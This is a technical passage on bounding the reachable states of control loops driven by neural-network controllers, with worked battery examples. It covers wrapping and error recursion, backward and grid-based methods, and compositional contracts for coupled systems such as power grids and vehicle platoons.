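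| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.201 |

The radius in the last column settles at 0.2. The second description of the controller is less precise than the first, which has no error, but it gives a far better result because it keeps the dependence on x.

Everett and colleagues measured the same effect on a system with a position and a speed, where a network with two layers of five neurons sets the acceleration. They defined the error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. When they bounded the network with CROWN and passed a plain range to the plant, the error over a five-step horizon was 654,556. When they substituted CROWN's linear expressions into the plant's equation, it was 1,590. Both calculations took about 0.02 seconds and used the same relaxation, so the 400-fold difference comes from ignoring how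 the acceleration depends on the state. The errors are so large partly because the controller steers the system toward a single point, which makes the area in the denominator tiny. In the battery example, the plain range is already 243 times too wide after five steps.

### The error recursion

The last column of the table follows a simple rule:

r(t+1) = L r(t) + e

Here r(t) is the radius of the computed set, L is the factor by which one step of the calculation multiplies the radius it starts with, and e is what each step adds. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

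r(1) = L r(0) + e

r(2) = L² r(0) + Le + e

r(t) = Lᵗ r(0) + e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

The sum in the last line is (1 − Lᵗ)/(1 − L), or simply t if L = 1. There are three cases:

- If L < 1, the radius approaches e/(1 − L), whatever it was at the start.
- If L = 1, the radius is r(0) + te, so it grows by the same amount at each step.
- If L > 1, the radius is Lᵗ(r(0) + e/(L − 1)) − e/(L − 1), which grows exponentially.

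For a starting radius of 1 and e = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 | 234 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 765 million |

A tighter bound on the network reduces e. If L is below 1, halving e halves the final radius. If L is 1.5, removing e only reduces the ten-step radius from 69 to 58. The analyst should therefore check L before spending hours of computing time on a tighter bound.

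In a real calculation, e grows with the width of the set. For an unstable ReLU neuron whose input ranges from −r to r, the upper line of the relaxation lies r/2 above the neuron's output at zero. Because this gap is proportional to the width, it acts like an addition to L. If a loop has L = 0.8 and the relaxation adds 0.3r at each step, the radius grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. If the same loop starts from a smaller set, every neuron may be stable, and then the relaxation adds nothing and the sets shrink.

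Part of e may also come from spread in the true states. Sensor noise and physical disturbances cause this spread, and a better calculation would not remove it.

### Contraction

A closed loop is contracting if each step reduces the distance between any two states to at most λ times its previous value, for some fixed λ < 1. The factor λ is a property of the plant and the controller, while L is a property of the calculation and can be much larger. In the battery example, λ is 0.5, and L is 0.5 with the link and 1.5 without it.

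For a plant x(t+1) = ax + bu and a controller with slope k, the width of the reachable set is multiplied by |a + bk| at each step, but a calculation with plain ranges multiplies it by |a| + |bk|. A controller stabilizes a plant by making bk cancel part of a, whereas the plain-range calculation adds their magnitudes. If the plant is unstable on its own, |a| is above 1, so the calculated range widens at every step however good the controller is.

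If the analyst can prove a value of λ over the relevant region, they don't need to compute an enclosure at each step. They can simulate one trajectory from the center of the starting set, and every other trajectory from that set lies within λᵗr(0) of it at step t. With λ = 0.9 and a starting radius of 1, that bound is about 0.005 after 50 steps. The analyst still has to allow for rounding and any disturbance.

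Proving λ requires bounds on how steeply the network's output can change throughout the region, and a suitable measure of distance. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* lists contraction among the certificates that can guarantee safety, but notes that such certificates are often hard to compute.

### The wrapping effect

In one dimension, an interval exactly describes any connected set. With two or more state variables, the reachable set usually is not a box, so enclosing it in one adds points outside the set. The wrapping effect is the growth of error from enclosing the set in a simple shape at each step before computing the next.

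Suppose a plant has no controller and each step rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin. An oscillating system behaves roughly this way when one axis is its position and the other its speed. The starting set is the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. After one step, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2 from the origin, so the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes runs from −√2 to √2 on both. The next step rotates that box, and the new box enclosing it is wider by another factor of √2. After ten steps, the computed box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, while the true set is still a square of the original size.

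Shorter time steps do not help, because each enclosure adds less error but there are many more of them. A step that turns the state by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. A full turn makes the box 16 times as wide in eight steps of 45 degrees, and about 480 times as wide in 360 steps of one degree.

Wrapping can also hide contraction. If each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20%, the true radius after ten steps is 0.11 times the original. The boxes grow by a factor of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, at each step, so the computed radius is 3.4 times the original.

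Enclosing the set in a disc removes the problem in this example. Rotation leaves a disc unchanged, so its radius shrinks by 20% per step and L equals the true 0.8. A regular octagon is also unchanged by a 45-degree turn. For other systems, the analyst may have to find a stretched or tilted ellipse that the loop maps into a smaller copy of itself, which is the same task as finding a measure of distance for a contraction proof. Everett and colleagues obtained tighter sets by using enclosing shapes with more sides, but computation time grew in proportion to the number of sides.

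Rotating a zonotope adds no error, but every relaxed neuron adds a generator at every step. To keep the calculation manageable, the analyst eventually has to replace many generators with a few. The resulting zonotope encloses the original, so this step can also add error.

### Nonlinear plants

When the plant's physics is nonlinear, the analyst has to bound the plant as well as the network. A Taylor model does this with a polynomial in the starting state and a small interval called the remainder. The polynomial preserves the dependence on the starting state from step to step.

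A worked example is an object that slows down under air drag. In scaled units its speed x changes at the rate −x², and its starting speed x₀ lies between 0 and 1. For the first 0.1 seconds, a reasonable polynomial is x₀ − x₀²t, where t is the time. The analyst guesses that the true speed stays within 0.013 of it, and then checks the guess:

1. Take any speed curve within 0.013 of the polynomial and work out the drag from it.
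2. Add up that drag over time to get a new speed curve.
3. Compare the new curve with the polynomial. Here the difference is at most about 0.0126.

Since this is less than 0.013, the calculation maps the guessed band into itself, and a standard theorem on differential equations guarantees that the true solution lies in the band. After 0.1 seconds, the speed is x₀ − 0.1x₀² plus or minus 0.013, which gives a range of −0.013 to 0.913, compared with the true range of 0 to 0.909. If the guess had failed the check, the analyst would have tried a wider remainder or a shorter time step.

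To include a controller, the analyst writes the network's output as another polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder, and substitutes it into the plant's equation. The polynomials stay accurate as long as the neglected terms are small. The remainders are intervals that don't record how they depend on the starting state or on each other, so error builds up in them over many steps. Large starting sets are difficult because the neglected terms grow quickly with the width of the set.

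*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) replaces the plant's curves with straight-line bounds. It first breaks a complicated formula into simple ones. For sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces new variables for x², log z and the number inside the sine. It then bounds each curve above and below with connected line segments, placed to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. To handle a product, it shifts the variables to make them positive and uses xy = exp(log x + log y). A small margin on each bound protects against rounding errors.

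The bounded plant is then piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so one mixed-integer program can describe both. More segments tighten the bounds but make the program slower to solve.

### Several steps at once

Sidrane and colleagues distinguish concrete from symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability computes an explicit set, such as a box, at every step and uses it as the starting set for the next. Symbolic reachability encodes several steps in one optimization problem and computes an explicit set only at the end. The problem contains one copy of the network and the plant for each step, and the output state of each copy is the input state of the next. The intermediate states can form a set of any shape because the problem never encloses them in an explicit set.

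For the plant that turns the state by 45 degrees at each step, concrete sets become 32 times wider in ten steps. If the analyst computes a box only at steps 5 and 10, each box widens the set by a factor of √2, so its width doubles overall. A single box at step 10 adds no width, because ten steps turn the initial square by 450 degrees, which maps it onto itself.

The symbolic method also keeps the link between state and output. If the program encodes the network exactly, the relaxation error disappears too, leaving the error in the plant's bounds and in the last enclosure.

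Computation limits how many steps a symbolic calculation can cover. Each additional step adds about the same number of constraints, plus an on/off variable for each unstable neuron. With 20 unstable neurons at each step, a ten-step program has 200 such variables. Sidrane and colleagues found symbolic sets significantly tighter, but considered the method too computationally demanding to use alone over long horizons, so they combined it with explicit sets computed at intervals. In a run with intervals of 5, 10 and 5, for example, the program restarts from an explicit set at steps 5, 15 and 20. It still computes a quick box at every step to get a range over which to bound the plant's curves. Those boxes affect how tight the bounds on the plant are, but the symbolic calculation does not start from them.

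An analyst who only needs a yes-or-no answer can skip the last enclosure as well. The program then checks whether any trajectory from the starting set can be in an unsafe state at a given step. This proves more properties than comparing boxes, but it doesn't produce a set to pass on to another model.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set reduces every source of error, because each part starts with a smaller radius. Everett and colleagues split the starting set of their position-and-speed system into 16 cells, followed each cell for five steps, and joined the results. The error fell from 1,590 to 34, and the running time rose from 0.017 to 0.263 seconds. Reach-SDP, a slower method that also bounds the network and plant together, had an error of 207 without splitting and took 43 seconds. With 16 cells, its error fell to 12, the lowest in the comparison, but its running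 time rose to 670 seconds.

Splitting reduces the starting radius, so it delays exponential growth but does not stop it. In the battery example with plain ranges, 100 cells reduce the radius after ten steps from 58 to 0.58. Even with 100 cells, the radius reaches 33 after 20 steps. Each additional step requires 50% more cells to keep the radius the same.

Splitting every state variable into equal parts soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, as it does with the inputs of a network. Everett and colleagues computed reachable sets for a model of a space station component with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds, but they did so without splitting, since even two cells per variable would have been impossible.

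A more selective method simulates the system from random starting states and records the smallest box around the simulated states at each step. If a cell's computed sets lie inside these boxes, splitting that cell further would not shrink the overall bound. Otherwise, the program splits the cell whose sets stick out furthest and repeats. The simulations only guide the splitting, so the bound is still sound.

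### Working from both ends

A forward calculation finds where the starting states can lead. A backward calculation works back from the unsafe states to find which earlier states could lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* combines the two, so that neither has to cover the whole horizon. To prove that a system avoids an unsafe set for 50 steps, the program might compute 47 steps forward and three steps backward. The proof succeeds if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets.

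Moving backward through a network is harder than moving forward because a ReLU output of 0 could have come from any negative number, so a layer-by-layer calculation soon gives an unbounded set. FABRIC instead uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the next state could be in the target. The first box this gives is loose, because the program has to bound the plant over the system's whole operating range. FABRIC then repeats the calculation over each new box until the box no longer shrinks much.

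This refinement made backward sets over five steps much smaller. The volume fell from about 25,700 to 125 for a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables, and from 151 to about 41 for a simplified car with four.

To prove that a system reaches a goal, the program needs a different backward set, containing only states that are certain to reach the goal. The set can leave out some of those states, but the last forward set must fit inside it. Finding such a set takes longer because the program has to check each candidate with a forward calculation.

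The gains were mixed. The table gives running times in seconds for the largest network tested on each system. Forward analysis proves in one run that the system avoids the unsafe set and reaches the goal, while the time for the combined method includes a separate run for each property.

| System | Horizon | Forward only | Forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 4 state variables | 20 steps | 3.3 | 25.6 |
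| Car, 4 state variables | 50 steps | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft orientation, 6 state variables | 10 steps | 7,223 | 14,841 |

Combining forward and backward analysis helped most on the longest horizon, although only three of the 50 steps ran backward. For the aircraft, proving only that it avoids the unsafe set took 4,182 seconds, less than the forward run, but proving that it reaches the goal took 10,659 seconds. These times don't measure how tight the forward sets were.

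### Computing on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is another approach, and it does not use enclosing shapes. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply it to learned controllers in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, computes a number V(x, t) for every point x on a grid over the state space. V is the closest the system can come to the unsafe set from x between time t and the end of the horizon, if every uncertainty takes its worst value. It is zero or negative if the system can enter the unsafe set.

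The calculation runs backward in time. At the end of the horizon, V is simply the distance from x to the unsafe set, with a negative sign inside it. At each earlier moment, V is the smaller of that distance and the worst value of V that the system can move to next. In the form of an equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

min{∂V/∂t + H, d(x) − V} = 0

where d(x) is the distance, and H is the lowest rate at which V can change along any possible motion of the plant.

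The network enters the calculation through H. For each grid point, the analyst uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the controller's output over all the measurements it could receive there, allowing for sensor error. This gives each point its own small envelope, which preserves the dependence of output on state except within the range of the sensor error. The unsafe region at any time is the set of points where V is zero or less. This set can have any shape, so the method avoids the error that comes from enclosing it in a simpler one.

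Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that propagates sets of states from one time step to the next. They tested both on a rover, described by its position in the plane and its heading, that moves at 1 meter per second near a round obstacle. Both methods computed the states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time. The comparison followed NNV's documented procedure, which was to enclose the set in a box at every step.

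| Volume of the computed set | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoVer-CoRe | 27.4 | 39.9 | 58.1 | 82.8 | 115.3 |
| NNV 2.0 | 50.9 | 94.9 | 162.2 | 260.9 | 365.3 |
| NNV 2.0 divided by RoVer-CoRe | 1.86 | 2.38 | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.17 |

They attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, which probably explains the growth but not the whole difference. When they ran NNV without the box at every step, the ratio at one second fell only from 2.38 to 2.04. Most of the excess at that point must have had other causes, such as looser bounds on the network or the plant. The version without boxes was impractical beyond about one second because the number of separate sets grew exponentially.

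In the developers' own test on one small system, the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The grid method scales badly because a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Its solution is also a numerical approximation, so a strict guarantee would need a bound on the grid's error.

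In a second case study, the rover navigated in the dark, and the bound on its position error grew by 0.1 meters for every second since it last switched on its headlights. This growth reflects real uncertainty about the rover's position. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover could safely drive without light from each state, and used this to decide when to switch the headlights on. For a conventional controller, they also simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each grid point, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the grid calculation found.

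### Horizons without an end

For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, a solver can in principle decide whether an unsafe state is reachable within any fixed number of steps. The analyst copies the exact constraints once per step, and the solver, working in exact arithmetic, eventually returns an answer. If the number of steps is unlimited, no program can answer correctly for every such closed loop. Results of this sort date from the 1990s.

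The reason is that such a loop can run any computer program. Two stacks of 0s and 1s, where the program adds and removes symbols only at the top, provide enough memory for any program. A single number q between 0 and 1 can represent a stack. Its base-4 digits, starting from the top of the stack, are 1 for every 0 and 3 for every 1. The needed operations are then simple:

- The top symbol s is ReLU(4q − 2) − ReLU(4q − 3).
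- Removing it changes q to 4q − (2s + 1).
- Adding a symbol s changes q to (q + 2s + 1)/4.

A ReLU network can compute all of these, and a few more neurons can track which instruction comes next. If the plant copies the controller's output into the next state, each control step carries out one instruction. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a state that means "finished" is then the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for every program.

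The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, and a little sensor noise would break it. It also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular controller, and often a simple one works. If the computed set at some step lies inside the starting set, every later state stays within the sets already computed, because the same bounds apply again from that step.

In the battery example with u = −0.5x + e, one step takes [−1, 1] to [−0.6, 0.6]. The charge can therefore never leave [−1, 1], so one step of calculation covers an unlimited horizon. With plain ranges, the first step gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Under the error recursion, the set can shrink only if L is below 1 and the starting radius is larger than e/(1 − L). When L is 1 or more and e is positive, the computed radius rises at every step, so the computed set never fits inside the starting set.

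## How the error grows across coupled components

A power grid has many controllers, and each one's actions change the measurements that others receive. An analyst can treat the whole grid as one plant with many state variables and compute its reachable set the same way as for a single loop. Alternatively, the analyst can compute a reachable set for each component separately and treat its neighbors' influence as a bounded disturbance.

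Analyzing the whole grid at once keeps the links between components, but the computation required rises steeply as the grid grows. Althoff (2014), in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, developed a method that works on a grid's full nonlinear equations. For n variables, most of its steps need computation proportional to n³, but bounding the error from linearizing the equations needs n⁵, so doubling the number of variables can multiply the computation by 32. Yue and Yogarathnam (2020), in the Brookhaven National Laboratory report *Formal Analysis for Dynamic Stability Assessment of Large Interconnected Grids under Uncertainties*, report that in the worst case the computation also doubles with each variable that appears in a nonlinear term.

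If the analyst takes one component at a time, the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of components, and each analysis can run on its own processor. But the combined result includes every combination of the components' states, even impossible ones. For example, two batteries whose orders always add up to 40 MW would appear able to supply any total from 20 to 60 MW.

### The coupled recursion

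Suppose each component has one state variable, which changes according to

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢxᵢ(t) + (the sum of cᵢⱼxⱼ(t) over its neighbors j) + error

Here aᵢ is the component's own factor, cᵢⱼ is the strength of neighbor j's influence on it, and the error is at most eᵢ in size. The analyst knows only that each xⱼ lies within a radius rⱼ of zero. In the worst case, every term pushes in the same direction, so the signs of the coefficients drop out:

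rᵢ(t+1) = |aᵢ|rᵢ(t) + (the sum of |cᵢⱼ|rⱼ(t)) + eᵢ

Writing all the radii as one list r gives

r(t+1) = M r(t) + e

where the matrix M holds the absolute strengths of influence. Row i of M has |aᵢ| on the diagonal and |cᵢⱼ| elsewhere. This is the single-loop rule with a matrix in place of L.

A learned controller affects these entries if it reads its neighbors' measurements. Suppose a neighbor's physical influence on a component is 0.3 and the network's response to that neighbor offsets 0.2 of it. A linear relaxation that keeps the link between the network's output and the neighbor's measurement gives an entry of 0.1, while treating the output as a plain range gives 0.5.

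The radii stay finite if the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches some vector without turning it.) For a matrix with no negative entries, an eigenvalue below 1 guarantees that there are positive weights v and a factor λ < 1 such that Mv ≤ λv in every entry. Let k(t) be the smallest number for which every radius rᵢ(t) is at most k(t)vᵢ, and let ε be the smallest number for which e ≤ εv. Then

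r(t+1) = M r(t) + e ≤ k(t)Mv + e ≤ (λk(t) + ε)v

so k(t+1) is at most λk(t) + ε. This is the rule for a single loop with a factor below 1, so k stays finite and so do the radii. They settle at (I − M)⁻¹e, where I is the identity matrix. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 or more and every component adds some error, at least some of the radii grow without limit.

If every row of M sums to less than 1, the proof works with all weights equal to 1. This condition is quick to check and needs no eigenvalues.

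Suppose every component has a factor of 0.5 on itself, a coupling of strength 0.3 to every other component, and an error of 0.1. With N components, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.3(N − 1). The table gives the radius of each component's computed set, which starts at 1.

| Components | Largest eigenvalue | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
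| 3 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 234 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 36 | 25 million |

The radius settles at 0.2 with one component and at 0.5 with two. With three, it grows each step by 10% plus the added error. Each component's own behavior is the same in every row, so an analyst who checked each one alone would find nothing wrong.

### When only the bound diverges

A diverging bound may or may not reflect a real instability. Suppose the three components are batteries at one substation, and xᵢ is the deviation of battery i's output from its schedule. Each controller halves its battery's deviation at every step and also responds to the other two.

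If the coupling is −0.3, each battery reduces its output when the others supply too much. When all three deviate by 1, each deviation becomes 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1 at the next step. A difference between two batteries shrinks by 20% per step. Every deviation combines these two patterns, and both shrink, so the system is stable.

If the coupling is +0.3, each battery moves in the same direction as the others. When all three deviate by 1, each deviation grows to 1.1, then to 1.21, and so on. The system itself is unstable, so a better calculation would not remove this growth.

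M is the same in both cases because it holds only absolute values. With a coupling of −0.3, battery 1 reaches 1.1 only if it starts at 1 and the other two start at −1. Battery 2 reaches 1.1 only if battery 1 starts at −1, so the two cannot both reach 1.1 in the same step. But each battery's range is calculated separately, so the next step starts from a box that includes all three batteries at 1.1.

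A calculation on the whole system keeps the signs. The table compares the radii, again with an error of 0.1 at each step.

| Step | One battery at a time | Whole system, coupling −0.3 | Whole system, coupling +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 234 | 0.64 | 234 |

All three calculations agree after one step because the starting box contains every combination of states, so the states do not yet depend on each other. The first step creates dependencies between them, which the separate calculations discard before the second step. With a coupling of −0.3, the real system stays stable with up to five batteries, but the separate bounds already diverge with three.

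The analyst can compromise between the two approaches by treating batteries 1 and 2 as one component with two state variables and battery 3 as another. The calculation then keeps the link between batteries 1 and 2. For a coupling of −0.3, the bounds settle at about 1.05 for each battery in the pair and 1.45 for the third. These are looser than the whole-system value of 0.64, but they are finite. It therefore makes sense to group components whose influences on each other partly cancel, and to cut the system where the coupling is weak.

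### Small-gain conditions

Control theorists often express the same requirement as a small-gain condition. If component 2 stays within r₂ of zero, component 1 settles within (0.3r₂ + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6r₂ + 0.2. The factor 0.6 is the gain from component 2 to component 1, and the gain in the other direction is the same. A deviation that travels from one component to the other and back returns at 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of its size, so it dies out. For two components with own factors below 1, the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1 exactly when the product of the two gains is below 1. With three components, each has a gain of 0.6 from each of the other two, or 1.2 in total, so deviations can build up.

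Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, use a condition of this kind to replace each subsystem with a simpler model and bound the resulting error in the whole system. They describe the condition as certifying that the subsystems interact weakly enough to keep signals from growing as they pass around a feedback loop. It also applies to nonlinear systems, with gains that are functions instead of numbers.

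The condition always holds when there are no feedback loops. If each component affects only the next one in a chain, the eigenvalues of M are the components' own factors. The errors then stay bounded over time but may grow along the chain. With own factors of 0.5, errors of 0.1 and couplings of 0.3, the radii settle at 0.2, 0.32, 0.39 and so on, never exceeding 0.5. If the couplings are 0.8, the first three radii settle at 0.2, 0.52 and 1.03, and the tenth settles at 36.

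Gains are magnitudes and ignore the sign of the coupling, so the small-gain condition also fails for the three stable batteries with a coupling of −0.3. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) criticizes earlier small-gain methods for leaving it unclear how to adjust the components' safety claims when the condition fails.

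### Contracts

A contract guarantees that a component's outputs stay in one set as long as its inputs stay in another. For example, a battery might stay within 20 MW of its schedule as long as the voltage at its connection stays within 5% of normal. Once every component has a contract, the analyst checks that each component's permitted inputs include everything its neighbors are allowed to produce. An engineer can then replace one component and recheck only that component against its contract.

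This reasoning is straightforward when influence runs in one direction, but it needs more care when guarantees depend on each other in a circle. Suppose each of two batteries is guaranteed to order at most 20 MW as long as the other does, because each copies the other's present order. Both guarantees are true, yet both batteries could order 50 MW without violating either one, since each would still be copying the other.

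A delay removes the problem. If each battery copies the other's order from the previous step and both start within 20 MW, then by induction both stay within 20 MW at every later step. In the DC model of a grid, however, power flows respond to every order without delay. A modeler who uses circular contracts should therefore make sure that each controller uses measurements taken before it acts.

Circular promises can also fail in continuous time. Take two variables that both start at 0 and change at the rates

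dx₁/dt = √x₂ and dx₂/dt = √x₁

If x₂ stays at 0, so does x₁, and vice versa. But x₁ = x₂ = t²/4 also satisfies both equations, so the two can leave 0 together. This is possible because the square root is infinitely steep at 0. Tan and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the rates of change have limited steepness, at least locally. ReLU networks also meet this condition.

### Negotiating the promises

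An analyst rarely knows in advance which guarantees will be compatible, but can find compatible ones by iteration. For example, suppose the two components have own factors of 0.5, couplings of 0.3 and errors of 0.1. Component 1 must stay within 0.6 of zero and component 2 within 2.

1. Component 1 stays within 0.6 if 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3r₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.6, which means r₂ can be at most 0.667.
2. The analyst tightens component 2's limit from 2 to 0.667. With that limit, it can tolerate an r₁ of up to 0.778.
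3. Component 1 already promises 0.6, so the two contracts fit.

Keeping component 1 within 0.4 requires component 2 to stay within 0.333. That in turn requires component 1 to stay within 0.222 and component 2 within 0.037. Component 2's own error is 0.1, so it cannot stay within 0.037, and the negotiation fails.

A set of limits r works at every future step if M r + e ≤ r. When all the errors are positive, such limits exist only if the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1, and each limit must be at least the radius at which the recursion settles. Here that radius is 0.5 for each component, which is why 0.6 worked and 0.4 did not. Contracts with one fixed range per component therefore cannot work for the three batteries with a coupling of −0.3. Their contracts would have to link the batteries, for example through a limit on the total, or cover only a limited horizon and widen with time.

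Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, automate this kind of negotiation over a fixed number of steps. For each subsystem, their program finds the largest disturbance under which the subsystem still meets its requirement. It turns that number into a limit on the neighbors' states, adds it to the neighbors' requirements, and repeats until nothing changes. For two subsystems, they prove that the resulting disturbance allowances are the largest possible among balls centered on zero.

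With more subsystems, the program must divide each one's tolerance among several neighbors, using weights chosen in advance. If a subsystem can tolerate a total disturbance of 30 from two neighbors and the weights are equal, each neighbor may contribute 15. If one needs only 5, the other cannot use the remaining 10. The contracts are still valid but may be stricter than necessary.

Monir and colleagues' main case is a DC microgrid, a small direct-current network, with two sources and three loads. Each source can supply up to 8 kW, and each load draws 0.3 kW. At step 15, every unit's voltage has to be within 45 V of the nominal 450 V. To fit the contracts together, the program also limits the voltages at earlier steps, since each unit's neighbors depend on them throughout. It found allowances for the neighbors' influence ranging from ±24.73 for one load to ±75.66 for another. The researchers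 then simulated the microgrid from four random starting points, and the voltages met the requirement each time. Four runs are weak evidence on their own, so the support for the contracts comes from the solver's calculation for each unit.

The microgrid has no learned controller. An analyst could model one by including an envelope of the controller's output in the equations of the unit it controls, but that unit could then tolerate less from its neighbors. Some of the study's contracts are not strict guarantees. When the requirement was to reach a target at some point within four steps, the program estimated the tolerance from 13 samples, with 95% confidence.

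Tan and colleagues seek proofs that hold for unlimited time. For each subsystem, their program searches for a function that defines a boundary no trajectory can cross. It uses this function to find the largest influence from neighbors that the subsystem can withstand and the smallest region in which the subsystem is guaranteed to stay. Subsystems exchange these limits only with their neighbors, without a central calculation. Under some technical assumptions, the exchange ends after finitely many rounds and finds compatible contracts if any exist, provided that influence runs in one direction or the subsystems are identical. The method requires every controller to be a polynomial, so a ReLU network would first need polynomial bounds.

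### Several learned controllers

In *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) applied decomposition directly to groups of neural controllers, which they believed no earlier method had done. Each agent, such as a vehicle, has linear dynamics that depend on its own state and its neighbors' states. Its controller adds the outputs of several small networks, one for each neighbor, and keeps the total within the equipment's limits.

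Their program merges these small networks into one for each agent. It also writes the cutoff as two more ReLU layers. If v is the raw order and the limits are −60 and 60 MW, as for the battery, the calculation is

z₁ = ReLU(v + 60), z₂ = ReLU(120 − z₁), u = 60 − z₂

A raw order of 80 gives z₁ = 140, z₂ = 0 and u = 60. An order of 20 passes through unchanged.

For each agent, the program then forms a box from the current ranges of the agent's state and its neighbors' states. It computes the largest and smallest next value of each of the agent's state variables with Reach-SDP, the slow but tight method from Everett and colleagues' comparison. These values become the agent's ranges for the next step. The program can process the agents in parallel within each step.

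One test used a platoon of nine vehicles, each following the one in front. Each vehicle's state consisted of its following-distance error, speed and acceleration, and its network had two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The program computed reachable sets for five steps of 0.1 seconds after the target speed dropped by 2 units. For platoons of up to five vehicles, Gates and colleagues also ran Reach-SDP on the whole platoon. The times are in seconds.

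| Vehicles | One vehicle at a time | Whole platoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 |
| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 |

With five vehicles, the whole-platoon calculation took more than 11 hours, about 2,000 times as long.

Gates and colleagues report that both calculations gave the same bounds, despite the large loss in the three-battery example, probably because both used boxes. An agent's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbors', and a box allows every combination of them. The exact range of the next state is therefore the same whether or not the calculation includes the rest of the system, as in the first step of the battery table. A whole-system method that encloses its result in a box after every step discards the same links between states as the separate calculations do. The comparison doesn't measure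 how much tighter the bounds would be if a method kept those links from one step to the next, and Gates and colleagues give no figure for how far their bounds exceed the true sets.

The platoon was also an easy case, because influence runs only backward from the lead vehicle and the horizon was half a second. The second test is closer to a grid, with four generation areas in a row, each affecting its neighbors, so errors can pass back and forth. Each controller adjusted its area's generation to hold the frequency steady when the load changed. The program covered three one-second steps, starting from ranges such as ±0.0001 for the deviation in rotor angle. Such short horizons and narrow ranges give coupled errors little chance to build up.

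The method also allows for uncertainty in the physics. If the plant's matrices lie between known extremes, it is enough to impose the bound at those extremes, because the condition is linear in the matrices. A 1% uncertainty in the platoon's physics made the computed sets visibly larger, as expected, since the true sets grow too.

### Power systems

Work on conventional grids is older and uses more realistic physics. The models combine differential equations for the generators with algebraic equations for the network. The algebraic equations determine the voltages at each moment from the generators' states at that moment, so any change at one generator immediately affects all the others.

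Althoff tested his method on the IEEE benchmark grids with 14 and 30 buses. Because the n⁵ step took most of the computing time, he looked for ways to divide the calculation. The divided calculation for the 30-bus grid took less time than the undivided one for the 14-bus grid. He also reports that computing the sets was orders of magnitude faster than simulating the grid from every corner of the starting set. This comparison favors his method, since the number of corners doubles with each variable.

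According to Zhang and colleagues, analysts have divided up the analysis of grids in two ways. One keeps a linear model of the whole grid and splits up only the calculation of the linearization errors. The other splits the grid itself into subsystems and computes a reachable set for each.

El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff (2017), in *Compositional transient stability analysis of power systems*, split the grid itself. Transient stability is the ability of generators to stay in step with the grid after a large disturbance, such as a short circuit. In their method, each subsystem is one generator and the bus it connects to. For each short time interval, the program does the following:

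1. Solve the network equations for one state, and guess a range around the resulting voltage and phase angle at each generator's bus.
2. Compute the reachable set of each generator in parallel, allowing any voltage and angle in the guessed range.
3. Join these sets, and use the network equations to compute the voltages and angles they allow.
4. If the result lies inside the guess, move on to the next interval. Otherwise, widen the guess and repeat.

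The guess is a circular contract, since the generators' sets depend on the voltages and the voltages depend on the generators' sets. We can justify it by considering the first moment at which a voltage could leave the guessed range. Until then, all the voltages were inside that range, so the generators were inside their computed sets. This kept the voltages inside the narrower range from step 3, and because voltages change continuously, they could not jump from there to outside the guessed range.

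The table gives the computing times for three small test grids, compared with Althoff's earlier method for the whole grid.

| Grid | Generator variables | Network variables | By generator | Whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generator, 2 buses | 2 | 4 | 9.78 s | 10.14 s |
| 2 generators, 3 buses | 4 | 8 | 24.2 s | 51.73 s |
| 3 generators, 9 buses | 6 | 35 | 50.72 s | 20 min |

The gain on the 9-bus grid is about 24-fold, mostly because the method removes the 35 network variables from the computationally demanding part of the calculation.

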